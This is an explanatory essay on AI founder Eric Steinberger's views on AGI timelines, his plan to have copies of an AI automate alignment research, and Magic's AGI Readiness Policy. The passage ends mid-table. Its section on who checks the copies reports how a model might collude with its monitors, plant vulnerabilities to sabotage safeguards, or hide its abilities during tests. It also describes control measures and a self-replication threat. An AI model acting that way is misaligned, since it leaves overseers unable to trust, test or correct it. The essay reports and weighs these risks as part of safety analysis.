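# Eric Steinberger's public views on AGI timelines, risk and safety

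## Who Eric Steinberger is and how he came to think AGI was near (to 2023)

Eric Steinberger is a Vienna-born AI researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Magic, a San Francisco company that trains its own language models to automate software engineering and AI research. He believes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, is near. He wants to reach it by building an AI that programs well enough to do everyone's job at Magic. He hopes it could also do much of the research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its developers and users intend.

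Steinberger has explained these views in only a handful of places, mostly podcast interviews and funding announcements, and several of the hosts and publishers had invested in his company, Magic. His fullest account of how he came to his views is in *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a September 2024 podcast episode from Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that invested in Magic. By then he had founded the company two years earlier, so he was describing the earlier years from memory.

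### Early work on games

Steinberger told Sequoia's host Sonya Huang that at 14 he went looking for something meaningful to do, and spent about a year on physics, mathematics, biology and medicine before he came across AI. A machine that could do the work of all those fields would spare him from choosing one, and from then on he had no plan B. A speaker biography from when he was 19, Sessionize's *Eric Steinberger*, puts the start of his self-study at 15, which would fit a year of looking around first. It gives his aim as taking part in research that would make superhuman general AI a reality "in a safe and beneficial way", so the way he presented himself mentioned safety some years before Magic existed.

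His first research was in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. DeepMind had used RL to build its Go program. Steinberger worked on poker-like games, in which players cannot see each other's cards. Around the end of high school he published *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, a paper that refined a method by Noam Brown, a researcher at Facebook AI Research (FAIR).

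In these methods, a program plays against itself many times. After each round, it works out how much better each alternative choice would have done at every decision. This difference is called "regret", and the program then picks high-regret choices more often. Over many rounds, its average play in a two-player game approaches a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. Poker has too many situations to list in a table, so Brown's version used neural networks to estimate the regrets and another network to learn the average strategy. Steinberger's version left out the network that learned the average strategy, which avoided the errors it introduced. By his own account, his version beat Brown's "by a little bit". Brown got in touch, and Steinberger worked with him for two years, partly while studying computer science at Cambridge.

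This kind of program can become very strong without any human games to copy. But it learns only its own game, so a poker program cannot write an email, however long it trains.

Steinberger co-founded ClimateScience, a charity that teaches children about climate change, in 2019, according to AIM Research's *How Magic AI Raised Millions to Revolutionize Coding*. He tried for three months to combine university, FAIR and the charity, then dropped out of Cambridge. Tech.eu's *CapitalG makes series A bet on Austrian/British AI assistant startup Magic.dev* (2023) calls him a Cambridge graduate, which his own account contradicts. He told Huang that he would never have started the charity, or anything else, if he had thought AGI was so close, so he changed his mind at some point between 2019 and the founding of Magic in 2022.

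### The AGI to-do list

Steinberger explains the change through his "AGI to-do list", the problems that someone would have to solve to build AGI. He remembers presenting a version of it at a conference in "2017 or so", while still at school. Class Central's *AI and Its Future* lists a 44-minute talk he gave on AGI at the WeAreDevelopers World Congress in 2018, which may be the same occasion. He says that the early list was wrong, and that he was sure of this at the time.

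Many items on the list seemed clear to him, but he had no approach for making a model reason in "the general domain", meaning about any subject and not just within the rules of one game. RL did not provide one, because each RL system needed its own closed world with its own score.

This gap mattered more to him than it might have to another researcher, because he likes to have the question first and then look for the answer. He told Huang that he dislikes research that consists of staring at a wall until the right question appears. He could not plan for AGI while general reasoning was not a well-posed question.

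Steinberger then saw some early results from language models, "especially code models", and concluded that there was now a way to work on general reasoning. He does not name the models or papers, but he recalls thinking "oh, damn it, this is not 20 years away". A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, it has to learn something about how proofs and programs work, and one model does this across nearly everything people write about.

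Steinberger was saying that the list had become, in his word, "executable", not that language models had solved reasoning. He told Huang that many things remained to work out, including the details of the algorithms and how to make them efficient. His remark about 20 years rules out a distant date but does not commit him to a near one. He became more definite only in 2024, when he spoke of a very small number of years. He still calls the list hypothetical until someone has actually built AGI.

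His reasoning is open to doubt, because seeing a direction for the last blank item on his list is good evidence that AGI is near only if the list is complete, and he had already been wrong once about what belonged on it. He had also wanted to build AGI since he was 14, which is a reason to be a little cautious about his sense that the time had come. But he did give something up to act on it, handing over a charity with about a thousand volunteers.

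### Combining reinforcement learning with language models

This gave him the idea to "take LMs and make them do the RL stuff". He pictures it as a chart with generality on one axis and performance on the other. RL had worked for ten years, but only in restricted domains. Language models worked in the general domain, but not nearly as well as an RL program works in its own game. Combining the two might achieve both generality and high performance, which is the top right corner of the chart.

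Pretraining and RL each supply something the other lacks. Pretraining teaches a model to produce text like the text it has seen, which is not the same as succeeding at a task, and nothing rewards the model for doing better than the people who wrote the text. RL rewards success directly, but it can only reinforce a success that has happened, and a program that starts by typing random characters would practically never produce working software. A pretrained model gets some attempts right from the beginning, so there is something to reward. In practice, a developer gives the model tasks with checkable results, lets it try each task many times, and adjusts it to make the kind of attempt that worked more likely. Programming suits this well because a computer can run the code and check whether it passes its tests.

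It is hard to define a reward for tasks like writing an essay or a business plan, where there is no game to win or test to pass. In 2022 it was not obvious that skill gained on checkable problems would carry over to these tasks. Steinberger did not claim to have the whole answer, and even in 2024 he said there was "no public successful recipe" for combining the two approaches, only good ideas.

He calls the idea a very simple kind of proposal. Other researchers were already applying RL to language models in 2022, mainly to make them follow instructions by rewarding the answers that human raters preferred. Some evidence from the time suggests that he held his version of the idea before it became popular. In February 2023, Alphabet's growth fund CapitalG announced its investment in a post, *Magic* (2023), which singled out the team's research on "neural memory and reinforcement learning" as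 what set the product apart.

On 12 September 2024, within days of the Sequoia episode, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained with RL to reason at length before answering, and other developers soon built similar models. This supports his view of what to try next, but it does not settle whether the rest of his list was right.

### Founding Magic

Steinberger founded Magic in 2022 with Sebastian De Ro, its chief technology officer, whom he had met through ClimateScience. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits to a stated public purpose alongside profit. Steinberger started with software because he thought an AI that could do the engineering at an AI company could go on to build everything else. He told Huang that an AI software engineer is therefore the "minimum viable AGI". He said video generators were of no interest from that point of view.

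Some of Magic's investors have also interviewed Steinberger, which matters when reading his statements. CapitalG led a $23 million round in February 2023, joined by Amplify Partners, the investor Elad Gil and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. SiliconANGLE's *Magic raises $23M to build an AI-driven tool* (2023) reports that Magic had six employees at the time. *Magic AI Raises $117M for Generative AI Coding Coworker Not Copilot* (2024) reports that the company raised $117 million a year later from CapitalG, Gil and NFDG, the fund of Friedman and Daniel Gross. A $320 million round in August 2024, whose backers included Sequoia and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, brought the total to $465 million, by AIM Research's figures.

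### What he said in public in 2023

His earliest dated statement as head of Magic is in the press release for the first of those rounds, reproduced in Venture Capital Access Online's *Magic.dev Raises $28 Million To Build AI Software Engineer* (2023). He said that technology had been just a tool for decades but would soon be a colleague. He added that AI assistants at work would matter as much as the industrial revolution had, and that "it's important to get this transition right".

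He did not say what getting it wrong would look like. The transition he had in mind seems to have been the arrival of AI in the workplace, and his quoted remarks do not mention AGI. The term appears lower down, in the company's unsigned standard description, which calls Magic "dedicated to building and safely deploying aligned, superhuman AGI".

He made an even more modest claim to TechCrunch, in remarks that SiliconANGLE quotes, saying that an AI colleague would help companies understand old code, get more out of their existing employees, and train new ones with less personal coaching. This was a sales pitch for a coding product, and it fits poorly with the belief that AGI had come within reach. By 2024 he had dropped that pitch, telling Huang that he did not expect "the whole assistant pitch" to last once models were good enough to automate the work.

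One quotation attributed to him does mention alignment. CapitalG's *Magic*, an undated profile on the investor's website, quotes him as saying that everything at Magic comes down to one goal, to "build aligned and complete AI to accelerate humanity's progress" on the hardest problems in the world. The stated purpose is acceleration, and "aligned" describes the AI he wants to build for it. He doesn't commit Magic to any particular safeguard there or explain what "complete" means. AIM Research attributes a similar remark to him, that Magic is building towards "AGI and safe AGI in particular", but does not name the interview it comes from.

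Steinberger's longest public conversation of the period is *Magic.dev CEO Eric Steinberger on making developers bionic* (2023), a 57-minute episode of Jason Calacanis's podcast This Week in Startups (episode 1744), released on 17 May 2023. Steinberger demonstrated the product and then discussed wider questions. The show's chapter list includes RL and "grounding" the model (17:32), how close more capable AI systems are (23:57), other views on the pace of AI (39:03), the origins of his positive outlook (43:14), and regulation and "choke points" (47:49). So he was discussing timelines and regulation in public by the spring of 2023, and the show's producers, at least, considered him an optimist.

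What he said about regulation is unconfirmed. The chapter titles give only the subject. Glasp's *Magic.dev CEO Eric Steinberger on making developers bionic* (2023), a machine-written summary of the episode, includes a line in favour of regulation and oversight, but it doesn't attribute the line to either speaker, so it can't be treated as his position.

### Main public statements to the end of 2024

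Most of the record dates from 2024. That year Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy, which sets out the safeguards it would adopt as its models became more capable, and a research update, *100M Token Context Windows* (2024). Steinberger also gave two long interviews, one to Sequoia and one to No Priors, a podcast that Elad Gil co-hosts (*Building toward a bright post-AGI future with Eric Steinberger from Magic.dev*, 2024). Metacast's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI* (2024), a podcast directory entry, gives the exact date of the Sequoia episode.

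| Date | Statement | Whose words | Investor involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Funding press release, in Venture Capital Access Online | His own where quoted; the passage on AGI is the company's | CapitalG, which also handled press enquiries |
| 17 May 2023 | Interview, This Week in Startups | His own; the description and chapter titles are the show's | None known |
| Undated, 2023 or later | Mission sentence, on the website of CapitalG | His own | CapitalG |
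| 2024 | AGI Readiness Policy | The company's | None |
| 29 August 2024 | Research update by Magic | The company's, signed "Magic Team" | None |
| 30 August 2024 | Interview, No Priors | His own; the description is the show's | Elad Gil, co-host |
| 10 September 2024 | Interview, Sequoia Capital | His own; the written summary is Sequoia's | Sequoia, the host's firm |

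## 2024: how soon he expected AGI, and why

Steinberger gave his clearest forecast on Sequoia Capital's podcast, Training Data. He told Sonya Huang that he wanted using Magic's product to feel like talking to his best engineer, who hears roughly what he wants, asks a few questions, is almost always right, and writes code that works. His end goal was to talk to his computer, go for lunch, and come back to find that it had built AGI. Huang asked how far away that was. He said "very soon", a "very small number" of years, but declined to name the number. When she suggested less than ten, he answered "way less".

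He also told her to multiply whatever he said by one and a half or two, because she had known him since 2022 and had learned to extrapolate "Eric's timelines". As a recent example of his optimism, he had expected Magic to learn to train very large models much faster than it did.

This is candid for a founder talking to an investor, but it makes the forecast hard to score. If he had two or three years in mind, the correction turns them into three to six, or between 2027 and 2030. It is also unclear whether his forecast was for an AI engineer that needs no supervision or for the AGI that this engineer would quickly build. He treats the two as nearly the same thing. He also expected AI to become more than "just another tab in your browser" over the next one to five years, but gave no measure for that either.

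He made the forecast some months before Sequoia Capital published it on 10 September 2024. In the main recording, he says he can't reveal how much Magic has raised. Magic announced the round on 29 August, and a short bonus section, recorded later, discusses the announcement. Huang also says that SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real code, "just came out". Its developers released it in April 2024, so the two probably spoke that spring. That was before OpenAI released o1-preview and made Steinberger's main idea famous.

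### The last big problem

He began his case for a short timeline with the problems other researchers had already solved. Models could handle images as well as text, take in very long inputs, and run at a reasonable cost. He said you would have to be "a reality denier to not see what's coming".

Some of this was less finished than he made it sound. Long inputs were Magic's own speciality, and in an August 2024 post Magic described a model that could take in 100 million tokens (word fragments), or about ten million lines of code. To test the model's memory, Magic gave it shuffled pairs of random strings and asked it to follow a chain from one string to the next. Nothing in a random string stands out, so the model has to remember all of them. At full length, the model recalled 85 to 95 percent correctly. That is impressive, but the test doesn't measure whether the model can do good work with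 what it finds. Magic admitted in the same post that its code-writing prototype was not good enough yet.

Steinberger thought the remaining problem was "general domain long horizon reliability", the ability to carry out a long task in any subject without a mistake that ruins it. He called this "probably the last big problem", and when Huang picked up on the word "last", he said "I hope so".

Other researchers disagree about this. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, argues that the field already has the three things AGI needs: the transformer architecture, large-scale pretraining and reasoning. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, points to cognitive deficits in current models and expects a longer wait. Nobody can show in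 advance that a problem is the last one before AGI, because solving it may reveal another.

### Thinking harder about some tokens

Steinberger thought the way to make models reliable was inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a question. A plain language model uses about the same amount on every token, whether the token is "the" or the decisive step of a proof. People writing a new theorem, a large program or a complex essay instead think hard about some parts and write the rest quickly. He wanted a model to be able to use a million times the usual computing power on a token that matters, and to get a useful result from it.

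The idea seemed obvious to him because poker and Go programs had worked this way for years. He said he would rather spend $1 billion on pretraining and a little more on inference than $10 billion on pretraining. He acknowledged that a big enough pretraining run might make the extra thinking unnecessary, but he thought the thinking would still help a lot.

The simplest version of the idea is "best of N", in which the model makes N attempts and keeps the best one. Steinberger thought this was "not terrible" if N is large enough. For example, if a model solves a task 14 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that 31 attempts all fail is 0.86³¹, or just under 1 percent.

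Real models gain less from repeated attempts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A few more attempts would help only with the mixed third, so the agent would still complete only around two thirds of the tasks. Something also has to pick out the attempt that worked, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for an essay. The extra computing therefore has to improve the thinking itself, and Steinberger did say that the model must use it "in a productive way".

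He was even more confident about the long run. He thought it very unlikely that the field would never reach something that "everyone would agree is AGI", even if all research stopped. He said it might not be able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers that has been unproven since 1859, but it would be pretty good.

This fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument, because if reliability is an unsolved problem, stopping research should leave it unsolved. He seems to have thought that known methods would produce AGI with enough computing power, and that better ideas would make it stronger and more efficient. Nobody can test the claim, because he said only "at some point" and research did not stop.

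### Why he wanted 99 percent

Huang pointed out that agents at the time scored about 14 percent on SWE-bench. This test gives a program a real problem report from an open-source project and checks its fix with the project's own tests. Steinberger said "I just don't care about 14 percent" and added that those agents were not using inference-time compute. He wasn't sure 80 or 90 percent would be enough, would not trust 96, and wanted 99 or more.

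He wanted such a high score because he didn't want to review the code. If one change in 20 is broken and nobody knows which, somebody has to read all 20. He considered a product that still needs this to be in a fundamentally different tier from one that doesn't. He compared it with self-driving cars, but said a company can launch a coding product earlier because bad code only requires a review, while a crash can kill you.

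Long tasks make 99 percent much harder to reach because errors compound. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, and the model gets each step right with probability p, then it finishes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 13% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
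| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets 98 percent of its steps right finishes only about 13 percent of 100-step tasks, close to the score that Huang mentioned. To finish 99 percent of them, it has to get 99.99 percent of its steps right, which means cutting its mistakes per step by a factor of about 200. Steinberger made the same point when he said the "nines are hard to get".

A model that can notice its mistakes and backtrack would do better than the example implies. Running the tests after every change, which is one use of inference-time compute, catches many errors before they spread.

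His standard is also stricter than his own description of a good colleague. He says his best engineer writes the code "and then someone else reviews it", so an AI could be as useful as that engineer well before anyone stops checking its code.

### What AGI would cost

Steinberger had ruled out building on another company's model because the owner could raise the price and launch a competing product. So Magic had to fund its own AGI development, while competing with companies that take in more than $100 billion a year.

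He told Huang that what matters is how much AGI costs, not how much each company can raise. He argued that if a company has all the right ideas and enough hardware, more hardware won't get it to AGI "substantially sooner". He gave no estimate, but said the cost was not $100 billion and was much lower than what the largest companies could spend. He said a small company that had AGI could use it to raise more money. He called this a bet, and admitted that if AGI did cost $100 billion, Magic would not have the money "and that's it".

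In August 2024 Magic had 23 people and 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An archived copy of its announcement gives its total funding as $515 million, while AIM Research and an article in The Decoder, *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing*, both give $465 million. Even if AGI cost only $5 billion, Magic would have needed about ten times what it had raised.

The argument's weak point is its condition that you already have all the right ideas. Nobody starts with them, and finding them requires experiments, which require hardware. A company with 100 times as many chips can try far more ideas in a year. Steinberger also argued that "sufficient" funding might give investors a better return than unlimited funding. That may well be true, but an investment can be worth making even if it will probably lose money.

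He discussed the same questions on No Priors that August. The episode's chapter list shows about four and a half minutes on the path to AGI, starting at 10:53, and a little over two minutes on how much compute is enough, starting at 15:18. The list gives only the topics, so whether he named a figure in the episode is unconfirmed.

### How the forecast compares with events

Steinberger correctly predicted that the field would turn to inference-time compute. Three episodes after his own, Sequoia Capital's podcast hosted his former collaborator Noam Brown and two OpenAI colleagues to discuss it and o1. The method differs slightly from his description, since o1 and its successors use the extra compute to write out their reasoning over many more tokens, rather than using a million times more on one token. OpenAI must already have been working on this when he spoke, so he deserves credit for judging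 the direction well, but not for discovering it.

His three examples of work that needs hard thinking were a theorem, a large program and an essay, and AI has made very uneven progress on them.

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Steinberger's remark that models kept beating benchmarks faster than prediction markets assumed. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. On 20 November that year, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released the proof. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

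But he had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something that even a system people agreed was AGI might not prove, and the proof came before people agreed that any system was AGI. His prediction didn't fail, because he was talking about a world where research had stopped. His example suggests that he expected general ability to come before exceptional mathematics. Williams raises the possibility that skill at mathematics and code doesn't carry over very far to other tasks, and that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

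For programs, the best measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The best models of March 2024 had a horizon of about four minutes. The horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that progress is still fast but getting harder to measure.

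These horizons are for a 50 percent success rate, but Steinberger asked for 99 percent. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 80 percent success, its horizon was only about an hour. Extending the curve to 99 percent gives something like ten seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result, but it expects the trend there to be similar. If so, doubling every four months would turn ten seconds into a working day around the end of 2029. Both extrapolations are shaky, and the second depends on the first, so they show little more than that Steinberger's forecast, after his own correction, is not absurd.

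AI may be further behind on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Models have improved least at essays and other work that nobody can check automatically. Newsroom America describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The last big problem Steinberger saw was reliability in the *general* domain, and these results suggest it is still open.

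AI has also started to speed up AI research, which was the point of his plan to automate Magic's own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Doubling the pace of research is a big change, but it is well short of AI doing everyone's job. The evidence is also hard to judge from outside, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR's evaluators found most informative, as they disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

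### What Magic delivered

Magic's own results are much more limited. In August 2024 Magic called inference-time compute "the next frontier in AI". It wanted customers to be able to spend $100 and ten minutes on an issue and reliably get the code for an entire feature. By then, its prototype had built a calculator and added a password-strength meter to an existing program. Magic said it was training a much larger model, LTM-2, and building two supercomputers with Google Cloud.

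Magic never released even the small version, LTM-2-mini, to the public, according to LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models. The catalogue's page on Magic, last checked on 1 December 2026, still lists that August 2024 prototype as the company's latest model. Magic published some efficiency figures in 2026, but the AI engineer that Steinberger described to Huang has not appeared.

Companies with far more money built the reasoning models Steinberger had been describing in the spring of 2024, which counts against his bet on cost. Money may not be the whole explanation, since he told Huang that one of his biggest weaknesses, especially early on at Magic, was "scaling the team effectively".

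## 2024: what he and Magic said about risk, alignment and the duties of AI developers

Steinberger has said much less about what could go wrong with AGI than about how soon it will arrive. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, he spends only a few sentences on alignment, while answering a question about what Magic is. In them, he proposes having AI do the alignment research.

### A million copies of a good researcher

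He told Sonya Huang that Magic could use a model capable of building AGI to "recursively improve alignment as well as the models themselves", so the number of human researchers would no longer limit the work. He gave the example of Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He said that if he had a Shazeer on his computer, he could "spin off a million of them and maybe alignment would just be solved". He immediately called this simplified and very idealistic.

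Spelled out, the plan goes like this:

1. Magic trains a model that does software engineering as well as its best people.
2. AI research is largely software work, including the experiments that alignment researchers run, so the model can do that research too.
3. A company can copy a model, which it can't do with a person. The number of researchers then depends on how many computers it can pay for.
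4. The copies find better ways to train and align models, Magic uses these to build a better researcher, and the cycle starts again.

Steinberger wanted to "press 'yes' on the money button" and have a computer cluster do the work his team would otherwise do the following week. Sequoia Capital similarly describes the goal on its page about Magic as automating AI research "to solve safe AGI".

The case for automating alignment research is better than his offhand tone suggests. Few people work on alignment, and if AI speeds up the rest of AI research, they will fall further behind. Automating their work too may be the only way to keep up.

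But the copies would speed up both capabilities and alignment research, and probably not equally. Researchers can fairly easily tell whether a new training method makes a model more capable by testing it. Telling whether the method makes the model aligned is much harder, because a model that behaves well in every test may have the right aims or may have learned what the testers look for. RL works best where a computer can check the result, so automated researchers will probably become good at capabilities research first. Steinberger didn't say how he would divide a million copies of Shazeer between the two.

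### Who checks the copies

The main objection is that the plan looks circular. Magic would be relying on a model to solve alignment, but it could only trust the model's research if the model were already aligned. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) list misalignment as one of four main areas of risk from AGI, with misuse, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment is especially bad in an automated alignment researcher, because that researcher helps design its successors' safeguards.

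OpenAI studies the possibility that a model might undermine its own safeguards. Its safety policy, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies, describes how a model might collude with the models that oversee it, or sabotage the safeguards over time by planting vulnerabilities in their code. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, add that a capable model might hide what it can do during tests, so the developer wouldn't know that the model needed the safeguards.

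This can go wrong even if the model isn't hostile. Suppose a proposed alignment method has a flaw, and each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of missing it. Ten independent reviewers would all miss it about six times in a million. Ten copies of one model may all have the same blind spot, in which case the chance that they all miss it is still 30 percent. A million copies would do the work faster, but their reviews wouldn't be independent.

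The usual reply is scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI whose work people can no longer check unaided. These methods rely on work often being easier to check than to do. One model might write a long argument that a training method is safe, while another looks for errors and earns a reward for each one that a person confirms. The person judges one alleged error at a time, which is much easier than judging the whole argument. A developer can also work in stages, using a model that people can still check to help check a slightly stronger one. To test the supervision, researchers can plant flaws and count how many it catches, although a capable model might hide its own flaws better than the researchers hid theirs.

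Another option is to use researchers you don't fully trust and limit the damage they can do. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that a system is safe: it can't cause serious harm, the safeguards would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. The first is hard to make for a million Shazeers, because the company wants them for their ability. The second might still work if the company restricts what the copies can access, records everything they do, and tests their code before running it.

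Companies have made little progress on any of this. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers' published plans on their measures against loss of control, and the median score was 6 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 30 percent, and Magic scored 5 percent. No company provided evidence that its measures would be good enough. The objection doesn't show that Steinberger's plan is impossible, but the part that would make it safe is still mostly at the research stage.

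Steinberger clearly knew about the problem. He offered to turn the whole conversation "into a scalable oversight podcast", but Huang then asked why Magic had started with software engineering, and Steinberger never explained how he would do scalable oversight.

His description of the product makes this gap more important. He divided AI tools into useless ones, assistants that you have to micromanage, and "the thing that manages you, basically". He thought there was hardly any stage between the last two where the AI and the user are equals. Once the model is more competent than the user, he thought, the user's job is to say what they want and answer its questions, and he didn't want to review its code. Skipping the review would be very pleasant in a product, but in alignment research the review is the safeguard, so something else would have to do it.

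### Jobs and life after AGI

Steinberger was much more relaxed about jobs. He told Huang that once models are good enough to automate work, "there's just no way the economy is not going to do that". He thought everyone knew this but didn't like talking about it. He compared the change to the shift away from farming: "We used to all be farmers. We're not farmers. We're fine." If the economy produces as much or more with fewer inputs, he said, people should be able to work something out, and "you just have to figure out distribution".

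The comforting comparison with farming leaves out why things turned out well. Farming fell from about 40 percent of US jobs in 1900 to less than 2 percent today, but this took generations, and people could move to factory and office work that tractors couldn't do. An AI that could do everyone's job at Magic could probably do many of the new jobs too, and Steinberger expected such an AI soon.

Economists argue that even if AI were better at every job, there might not be enough computers to do all of them, in which case people would keep the jobs where AI's advantage is smallest. But those jobs might not pay enough to live on.

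This is why distribution matters so much, and it would be harder if another of Steinberger's predictions came true. He told Huang that the value created by AI would go to whoever owns the AGI and the hardware, and "never at the application level". If he is right, a few companies would collect much of the income that people now earn as wages, and somebody would have to get it from them to distribute it. He didn't suggest a tax, shared ownership or any other way of doing this. He is probably right that distribution is "not a hard problem from economic principles", but it could be a very hard one politically, and his own company is among those that would have to give something up.

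The hosts of No Priors gave these questions more time in their episode of 30 August 2024. The chapter on the impact of AGI lasts about five and a half minutes, and the next one, on Steinberger's "north star" for Magic, lasts almost three and a half. In their description, the hosts promise predictions about life after AGI, provided people handle the transition "with care". This condition resembles his 2023 remark about getting the transition right, but the wording is the show's, and what he predicted is unconfirmed.

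### The AGI Readiness Policy

Magic's account of its duties is more detailed than anything Steinberger has said in his own name. Its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy lists four ways its models might become dangerous, including biological weapons as a "potential" fourth. For each, it gives an example of the level of ability that would require strong safeguards.

| Threat | Magic's example of a dangerous level |
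|---|---|
| Cyberoffense | An expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure falls at least tenfold, or an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate has a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing |
| AI research and development | The model dramatically speeds up AI progress, or can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers |
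| Autonomous replication | With access to its own weights, and if someone prompts it to, the model could live off cybercrime and make any number of copies of itself |
| Biological weapons | With the model's help, a non-expert could make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert could make a new biological threat |

The second row describes Steinberger's plan. He wanted a model that could do the work of a researcher like Noam Shazeer, and Magic's policy treats a model that can replace high-level researchers as a danger. Magic therefore can't succeed at its main goal without reaching one of its own danger levels. The policy allows this, because Magic promised to have strong safeguards when it built such a model, not to avoid building one.

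Magic had not written the tests for these dangers when it published the policy. It promised to develop them with outside experts before deploying frontier coding models. It would treat the tests as urgent once its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems that its makers keep updating so that models can't have memorised the answers. Magic also planned to use private benchmarks.

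If a model passes 50 percent at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full set of danger tests and planned safeguards to the policy before it does much more development or releases the model. If the tests aren't ready by then, it must stop developing the model until they are. If the tests show that a danger has crossed a "red line", Magic must apply safeguards, and in the worst case delay or pause development until it has contained the danger.

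Magic described its safeguards only in outline. For released models, it gave the examples of training them to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their output. It also promised to make its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, extremely hard for criminals and eventually governments to steal. Its engineers must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model passes the threshold, and a staff member must report the scores to the board every quarter.

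A coding benchmark is a sensible warning test for a small company because it is cheap to run and its score is hard to dispute. But Magic checks the score at the end of a training run and adds stronger security only once there is evidence that the model has dangerous capabilities, so the model could be stolen before that security is in place. A coding score also reveals little about what a model can do in biology.

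Magic may also raise the threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe to spread freely, provided that the board approves and outside security and safety advisers have given their views. Leading models passed 50 percent long ago, so even a model well behind the frontier would now reach the threshold, and Magic would have a reason to raise it.

### The nuclear comparison

In its 29 August 2024 post announcing its long-context model and new funding, Magic wrote that sufficiently advanced AI should be treated "with the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry". It said it wanted to be great at cybersecurity and to "push for higher regulatory standards", and it advertised for a head of security to lead the effort.

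This is a stronger position on regulation than anything on record from Steinberger in 2023, but it is only a short paragraph in the recruitment section at the end of a technical post, and Magic didn't name a law, regulator or standard that it wanted. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it can start a reactor, and independent inspectors check that it follows the rules. Under the AGI Readiness Policy, Magic runs its own benchmarks and reports the results to its own board. Taken literally, the nuclear comparison would require Magic to give up much of that discretion, but the job advertisement suggests that the company was thinking mainly of theft.

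Steinberger didn't mention either document in the Sequoia interview. Even in the bonus section, which came after the post, he and Huang discussed only the test of long-context memory. The post quotes him by name on the supercomputers Magic was building with Google and Nvidia, but the sentence about the nuclear industry is signed only "Magic Team". As chief executive he presumably approved both documents, so it's fair to hold him responsible for them, but quoting them as his own views would go too far.

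### How outsiders rated the policy

METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve policies and found seven in Magic's. One is a commitment to halt development under certain conditions, which only eight of the companies had made. METR did not list Magic among the nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, or among the seven that promise to bring out a model's full abilities during testing.

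The first of these gaps is smaller than it looks, because Magic came close to promising that it would cancel a release, though it never wrote this plainly. METR's own extracts include Magic's promise that, before publicly deploying models beyond the current frontier of coding, it will test them for dangerous abilities and make sure it has sufficient protection in place. Magic also required safeguards before wide release if the tests found a danger.

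The second gap is more serious, especially for Magic. A model may do badly on a test because the tester used it badly, and METR names inference-time compute, which is central to Steinberger's technical plan, as one of the things that can change the result. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of solving each LiveCodeBench problem, well below Magic's threshold. With five independent attempts at each problem, it would solve 83 percent. Real models gain less from repeated attempts, but a score means little unless the company also fixes how much compute the model may use.

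Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, were harsher. They scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria, and Magic came tenth with 11 percent, ahead of Naver and Cohere.

| Area | Magic | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 12% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
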